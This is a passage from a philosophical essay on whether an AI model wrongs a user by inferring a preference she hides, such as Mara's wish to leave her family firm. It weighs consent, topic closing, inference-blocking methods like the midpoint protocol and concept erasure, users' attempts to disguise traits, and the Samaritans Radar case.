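People may hold back even if nobody has modeled them. Someone who reads the story and stops confiding in an assistant loses just as much even if that assistant models nobody. They object to a practice that made it reasonable to be afraid, and Mara shares that objection only if she is afraid too.

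Crawford tests a principle by what would happen if everyone relied on it, so the effects of a general practice bear on the single case. That other people would hold back therefore counts in favour of Mara's complaint, even if she never holds back herself. The company could reply that it relies on a narrower principle, which permits such inferences only when nobody will find out. If everyone could follow that principle perfectly, nobody would hold back because of it. But companies are poor judges of which secrets they can keep. It would also be hard to justify to users a principle that is harmless to them only while they don't know about it.

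Telling users doesn't remove the difficulty. If the company told Mara about the estimate, she could no longer complain that it was modeling her behind her back. But she might feel unable to ask the questions she could ask freely when she didn't know about it.

### What can people's reactions show about wrongs?

People can't react to an estimate they never learn about. Monteiro and colleagues had to show participants the inferences in order to ask about them, so the participants, unlike Mara, knew what had been inferred. Calo makes a similar point about the Peeping Tom, that people who hear the story already know what the victim doesn't. Researchers could get closer to Mara's case by describing two companies that hold the same estimate about a user, one that will use it and one that certainly never will, and asking whether the user has a complaint against each.

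Even then, the answers would not settle the moral question. People can feel uncomfortable when nobody has wronged them, as when a friend accurately points out that they seem lonely, and they can feel comfortable with something that does wrong them because they are used to it or think they can't prevent it. Surprise makes people more uncomfortable with an inference, so if discomfort measured how badly the inference wronged them, a company could wrong its users less just by making intrusive inferences routine. Surprise more plausibly matters because people can't have agreed to something they didn't expect. In that case, the discomfort points to a moral reason, but that reason still needs a separate argument.

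Attitudes are better evidence about what people have permitted, but each person can give permission only for herself. If 17 of 18 users are happy for an assistant to draw a conclusion about them, it doesn't follow that the other one has agreed. Averages are more useful for showing what a company should have expected. Rumbold and Wilson require a reason to think that someone wants a fact kept private, and averages can provide that reason for whole kinds of fact. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, average comfort with the platform using an inference was 4.17 for interests but only 3.11 for relationships, so a company has some reason to be more careful about relationships whoever the user is. Participants' views showed no consistent pattern for goals, which would include Mara's wish to leave her job.

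## Can a system respect a wish for concealment without modeling what is concealed?

A company can take more care with a category of facts, such as those about relationships, without knowing anything about a particular user. Respecting Mara's wish for secrecy looks harder. A friend can steer the conversation away from her plans when her father is in the room because the friend knows what she is hiding. If the assistant also has to detect a secret before it can leave it alone, respecting her wish requires the inference she would object to.

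### How much does the assistant have to know?

The assistant might know only that Mara's career plans are off limits. It might also know that she is hiding something about them, or even that she is hiding a wish to leave. Knowing that a topic is off limits doesn't require knowing whether it contains a secret. Hospital cleaners, for example, can follow a rule against reading patients' records without knowing whether a patient is seriously ill or only came in for a check-up.

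Someone can also know that there is a secret without trying to learn what it is, like a person who overhears the neighbours quarrelling but tries not to follow the details. Rumbold and Wilson think that someone who receives a salacious email meant for another person should not read it. He has to see enough of it to realise that it isn't for him, but he needn't read on.

For most purposes, the assistant needs to know only that the topic is off limits. It can then avoid raising Mara's plans and storing or sharing conclusions about them. But a closed topic can also be evidence about her plans, and the strength of that evidence depends on who closes it. Suppose users have to close the topic themselves, and 30% of those who want to leave their jobs do so, compared with 10% of contented users. If Mara closes it, the odds that she wants to leave triple, as they do with each of her four questions,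 and the assistant's credence that she does rises from 0.1 to 0.25 before she has asked anything. Now suppose the company closes the topic for everyone, and 40% of those who want to leave and 50% of contented users open it. If Mara leaves it closed, the odds rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the credence reaches about 0.12.

The boundaries between topics aren't always clear, though. A question about notice periods is plainly about work, but a question about flats in another city is about housing, and bears on Mara's career only because of what it suggests about her. To recognise the connection, the company has to know that people who want to leave their jobs often ask about flats elsewhere. It could use this general knowledge to stop its software from combining the two kinds of question for any user, without needing an estimate about Mara.

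Choosing which topics to close is harder, because people differ in what they want to hide. Rumbold and Wilson mention a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. She may consider it highly private, though people in an English village would see nothing private in it. A company that wanted to protect such photographs only for the people who mind would first have to work out who is an Orthodox Jew.

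### Not asking, asking permission and closing topics

The assistant could avoid asking Mara questions. Rumbold and Wilson quote the writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, a delicatessen owner who looked after his neighbours' house keys. People trusted him partly because he didn't think it was his business whom they let into their homes. The assistant could similarly tell Mara how long notice periods run without asking anything further. Some of its answers would be less useful, because it couldn't ask whether she wanted to live in a flat or let it out. The bigger drawback is that the assistant could still make the inference, because Mara's four questions alone support a credence of 0.9.

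Asking permission works badly if the request is too specific. "May I work out whether you want to leave your job?" shows Mara what the assistant suspects, and her refusal would be evidence that she does want to leave. The company could avoid this by asking every new user for permission to draw conclusions about their working life, but users would have to decide before they knew what their messages would reveal.

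Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so they can accept or reject it before the system uses it. Users would then know what they were agreeing to, but the system would already have drawn the inference. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that frequent reviews take effort, and that approving every action of an outside tool might become too burdensome.

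Letting Mara mark topics as closed would take less of her time. One participant in that study suggested keeping personal life private, letting the platform see day-to-day tasks but not use them for personalisation, and letting it use professional matters, including long-term goals. Mara's secret is a professional goal, so this scheme would let the platform use it, though the scheme might suit many other people. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people's preferences vary so much within each category that banning whole categories would be too restrictive. A narrower label, such as "leaving the family firm", would fit Mara's case exactly but would also reveal almost all of her secret to the assistant.

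### Blocking the inference

A technical block tries to remove whatever reveals one trait and keep the rest of what a user discloses. Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, designed one for services that use people's ratings of films or other items to recommend more of them. The service already has ratings from people who disclosed the trait, such as their political affiliation. In simplified notation, it models a user's rating $r$ of a film as

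$$r = a + tb + n.$$

Here $a$ is the rating the user's other tastes alone would produce. The trait $t$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, $b$ is the size of its effect on ratings of that film, and $n$ is random noise.

In the *midpoint protocol*, the service tells a user how much a private trait shifts ratings of each film, and she removes the effect of her own trait before submitting her ratings. Suppose wanting to leave one's job raises people's ratings of a film about starting a new life by 0.6, and being content lowers them by 0.6. Mara would give the film 4.6, and a contented colleague with the same other tastes would give it 3.4. She subtracts 0.6, he adds 0.6, and both submit 4.0. The service learns about their other tastes but can't tell which of them wants to leave.

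If the model is correct, no algorithm can infer the trait from the submitted ratings better than by guessing, and no other protocol that fully protects the trait allows more accurate predictions of ratings. Real ratings fit the model only approximately, so Ioannidis and colleagues also tested the method on three datasets, protecting attributes such as gender, age and political affiliation. Algorithms had inferred such traits from unaltered ratings with 65% to 86% accuracy. With the protection, algorithms shown one person with the trait and one without it picked the one with the trait less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions of people's ratings became only 2% to 5% less accurate.

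This protocol largely avoids the detection problem. Mara already knows whether she wants to leave and removes the traces herself, so the service doesn't have to find out. The only information it gets is that she is using the protocol for this trait, which contented users can do too.

However, the service needs data on how the trait affects other people's ratings, so someone has to define the trait and collect examples from people who have disclosed it. This is fairly easy for gender, but people who openly say they want to leave a family firm may behave differently from people who hide that wish. The company could wait to see which users resigned, but it would then be tracking people's careers to protect their privacy. Anyone with access to the company's estimates of these effects could also use them to infer the trait from unprotected ratings.

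Mara can't subtract 0.6 from a question about flats. In a language model, engineers can instead try to remove a concept from the internal states. In a simple version, they collect conversations with users who want to leave their jobs and with users who are content, then average the model's internal states for each group. Let $w$ be a vector of length 1 that points from one average to the other. The engineers replace each internal state $h$ with

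$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

This deletes the part of the state along the line between the two averages, so the averages become the same. A linear probe can then no longer use that difference, but a more complicated classifier may still find the trait, and the model may infer it again from the words of the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that steering failed to keep stereotypes out of the answers. The method also needs labelled conversations, so the company must recognise the wish in some people before it can try to stop the model from recognising it in Mara.

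### Could Mara hide it herself?

If Mara could reliably disguise her wish, nobody else would have to detect anything. In *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (2023), Waniek, Suri and colleagues tested how well people can do this unaided. In one task, participants read a review, learned the author's gender, and chose three of eight words to replace with synonyms to make the gender harder for an algorithm to predict. Four of the words were strong clues and four were weak. Other participants chose photographs to remove from a set to hide which country they came from, or altered a social network to hide a link between two people.

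The study had 1,168 participants, including those who tried to infer the attributes. The participants who tried to hide the attributes did about as well as random choices, and algorithms did better in every task. But the program that predicted gender was a simple word-counting classifier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with language models in June and July 2025. They showed 240 American adults short synthetic comments and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation, a model could infer from each. On average, participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

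After learning the answer, participants rewrote each comment to prevent the inference. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. A model could infer from one comment that the writer was a taxi driver. The comment mentioned that people respected the writer more for driving them around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Rewrites that made a comment vaguer or more general tended to work better than those that only changed its wording.

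Wang and colleagues told both the participants and ChatGPT what to hide. So if Mara wanted similar help from a chatbot, she would have to tell it her secret. Her task would also be harder than the participants', because her questions reveal her secret mainly in combination. The figures are only a rough guide to her chances, since none of the eight attributes was a preference and newer models may be better both at drawing inferences and at preventing them.

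### Inferring first, then deleting or telling

The assistant could instead draw the inference, recognise it as something Mara would want to hide, and delete it. Basu's *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) describes a problem with deliberate erasure. Under the punishment called *damnatio memoriae*, authorities tried to erase every record of a person's existence. But somebody had to remember whom to erase, and historians can study the gaps to work out who is missing.

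Deleting the estimate about Mara raises the same problem. Her next question may lead the assistant to estimate 0.9 again, unless the company keeps a list of conclusions not to draw. If only Mara's list contained "whether she wants to leave the firm", anyone who found it would guess her secret. Putting the equivalent entry on every user's list would not reveal anyone's secret.

Deleting an inferred preference limits what a thief or a court could obtain, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks it was wrong to infer it, just as burning a misdirected letter doesn't excuse having read it.

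Telling Mara about the inference would let her object to it. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish correcting a false inference from restricting the use of a true one. The inference about Mara is true, so if she could only mark it as wrong, she would have to lie to object, and the assistant would have to either believe her against the evidence or ignore her. A "don't use this" button would let her refuse without saying whether the inference was correct. But someone else might see the notice on her screen, and if she hadn't yet admitted to herself that she wanted to leave, she might not want to hear it first from her software.

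### When someone may need help

These options assume that leaving a secret alone does no serious harm. The strongest reason to infer it anyway is that some people hide things that put them or others in danger. In October 2014 the charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the public tweets of people they followed for phrases that might suggest distress, such as "I hate myself". If Radar found one, it emailed the follower a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support. In its launch statement, Samaritans called Radar "an online safety net" that would reduce the chance of people missing a call for help.

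Radar scanned people's tweets without informing them or asking for their consent. The charity said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. According to Responsible Data (2016), some people praised the tool, but many in the UK's mental health community reacted strongly against it. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* reported fears that trolls would use the alerts to target people, and a petition against the tool with more than 1,200 signatures. To opt out, people had to identify themselves to the charity by sending it a direct message (ITPro, *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*).

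Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and apologised to anyone it had distressed, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app* (2014). It closed the tool permanently in March 2015. Civil Society later reported that the charity's chief executive attributed the closure to concerns about data protection and privacy, and said the charity had deleted the associated data.

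Radar revealed its inferences to other people, so the reaction to it doesn't show that inference alone wrongs anyone. The reaction does show that a protective purpose doesn't settle who should receive the result. Sending the helpline's number privately to the person who wrote the tweet would have served part of that purpose without alerting trolls.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one tweet in 1,000 comes from someone in crisis, and a filter catches 80% of those tweets but flags 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 999, so about 93% of the alerts would be mistaken. These numbers are invented, but any filter for something rare has this problem.

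A good purpose might remove the wrong altogether or only outweigh it, and we can tell which by asking what the person could fairly expect afterwards. Suppose Leo concludes from what Mara says over lunch that she may be suicidal, and phones her sister. If he is mistaken, he owes Mara an explanation and perhaps an apology, even if phoning was reasonable. This suggests that his purpose outweighed her complaint without removing it. Rumbold and Wilson similarly think it may be right to tell the family that one's sister has lost her job, so that they can support her, even though this infringes her right to privacy. But if Leo had only worried in silence and been mistaken, he would hardly owe Mara an apology, so her complaint seems to be about the phone call rather than the inference.

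People sometimes have mixed feelings about concealment. Rumbold and Wilson describe someone who leaves a diary of suicidal thoughts where a loved one can find it, half by accident and half in the hope that they will. Some people who tweet about their distress may feel the same way, and the charity noted that some go online hoping that someone will reach out. An inference may not wrong these people. But a tool can't identify them in advance, so their hopes don't justify scanning everyone without asking.

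Any exception for emergencies also raises the detection problem again. Suppose Mara closes the topic of her health, and the assistant may override her choice only if her life is in danger. It then has to model her health to find out whether the exception applies. A more limited check could respond when someone writes that she wants to die, without keeping an estimate about her. This would miss people who reveal their distress gradually, and catching them would require modeling many people who are in no danger.

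Mara's wish to leave the firm puts nobody in danger, so this argument doesn't justify inferring it. The company might still want to help her, for example by warning her about a contract clause that would bar her from working for a competitor. But it could give that warning to everyone who asked the assistant to check a contract, whether or not they wanted to leave.

### Could there be a duty to stay ignorant?

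Some accounts of privacy seem to imply that other people should stay ignorant. Matheson (2007), in *Unknowableness and Informational Privacy*, argues that a person's informational privacy depends only on whether others know personal facts about her, not on whether they could find out. If Mara has a right to privacy in this sense, others apparently have a duty not to know her secret. *Privacy and lack of knowledge* (2013) denies that having privacy about something is the same as others not knowing it. On that view, a duty not to know would need some other basis.

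One objection is that people can't have a duty to become ignorant of what they already know, because they can't forget things at will. Basu replies that people have some control over forgetting. For example, they can keep a memory from affecting their other thinking, which she calls *siloing*. Leo may be able to silo what he learned over lunch, though he would still know it in the ordinary sense. The objection is much weaker against a duty to *stay* ignorant, which he could have followed by not pursuing the question. It is also weaker when applied to a company, which can delete an estimate or choose not to calculate it.

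People can avoid learning something without first knowing what it is, because a duty not to find out can specify a question without giving the answer. In a double-blind drug trial, the doctors know that some patients are receiving a placebo, but the trial's design keeps them from finding out which. A company could similarly commit to not finding out whether any of its users want to leave their jobs.

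The privacy standard that Ioannidis and colleagues use defines this kind of ignorance exactly. Nothing a user submits should help anyone infer the trait. If one person in ten wants to leave, the best estimate of the probability that Mara does should still be 0.1. An assistant that reads her four questions can't meet this standard, because the questions are evidence whether or not anyone uses them. But the company could still have a weaker duty not to combine them, which it could fulfil without knowing what they would reveal.

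Any duty to remain ignorant has to leave room for duties to find things out. The philosopher Jimmy Licon argues that people who rightly believe some knowledge would be enough to make them do the right thing, but avoid it out of self-interest, ought to acquire it if they are aware of it and can get it. A company that switched off every check for distress so that it would never have to respond might be in this position. But a company that avoids finding out whether Mara wants to leave her job isn't escaping any duty to help her, so Licon's argument gives it no reason to find out.
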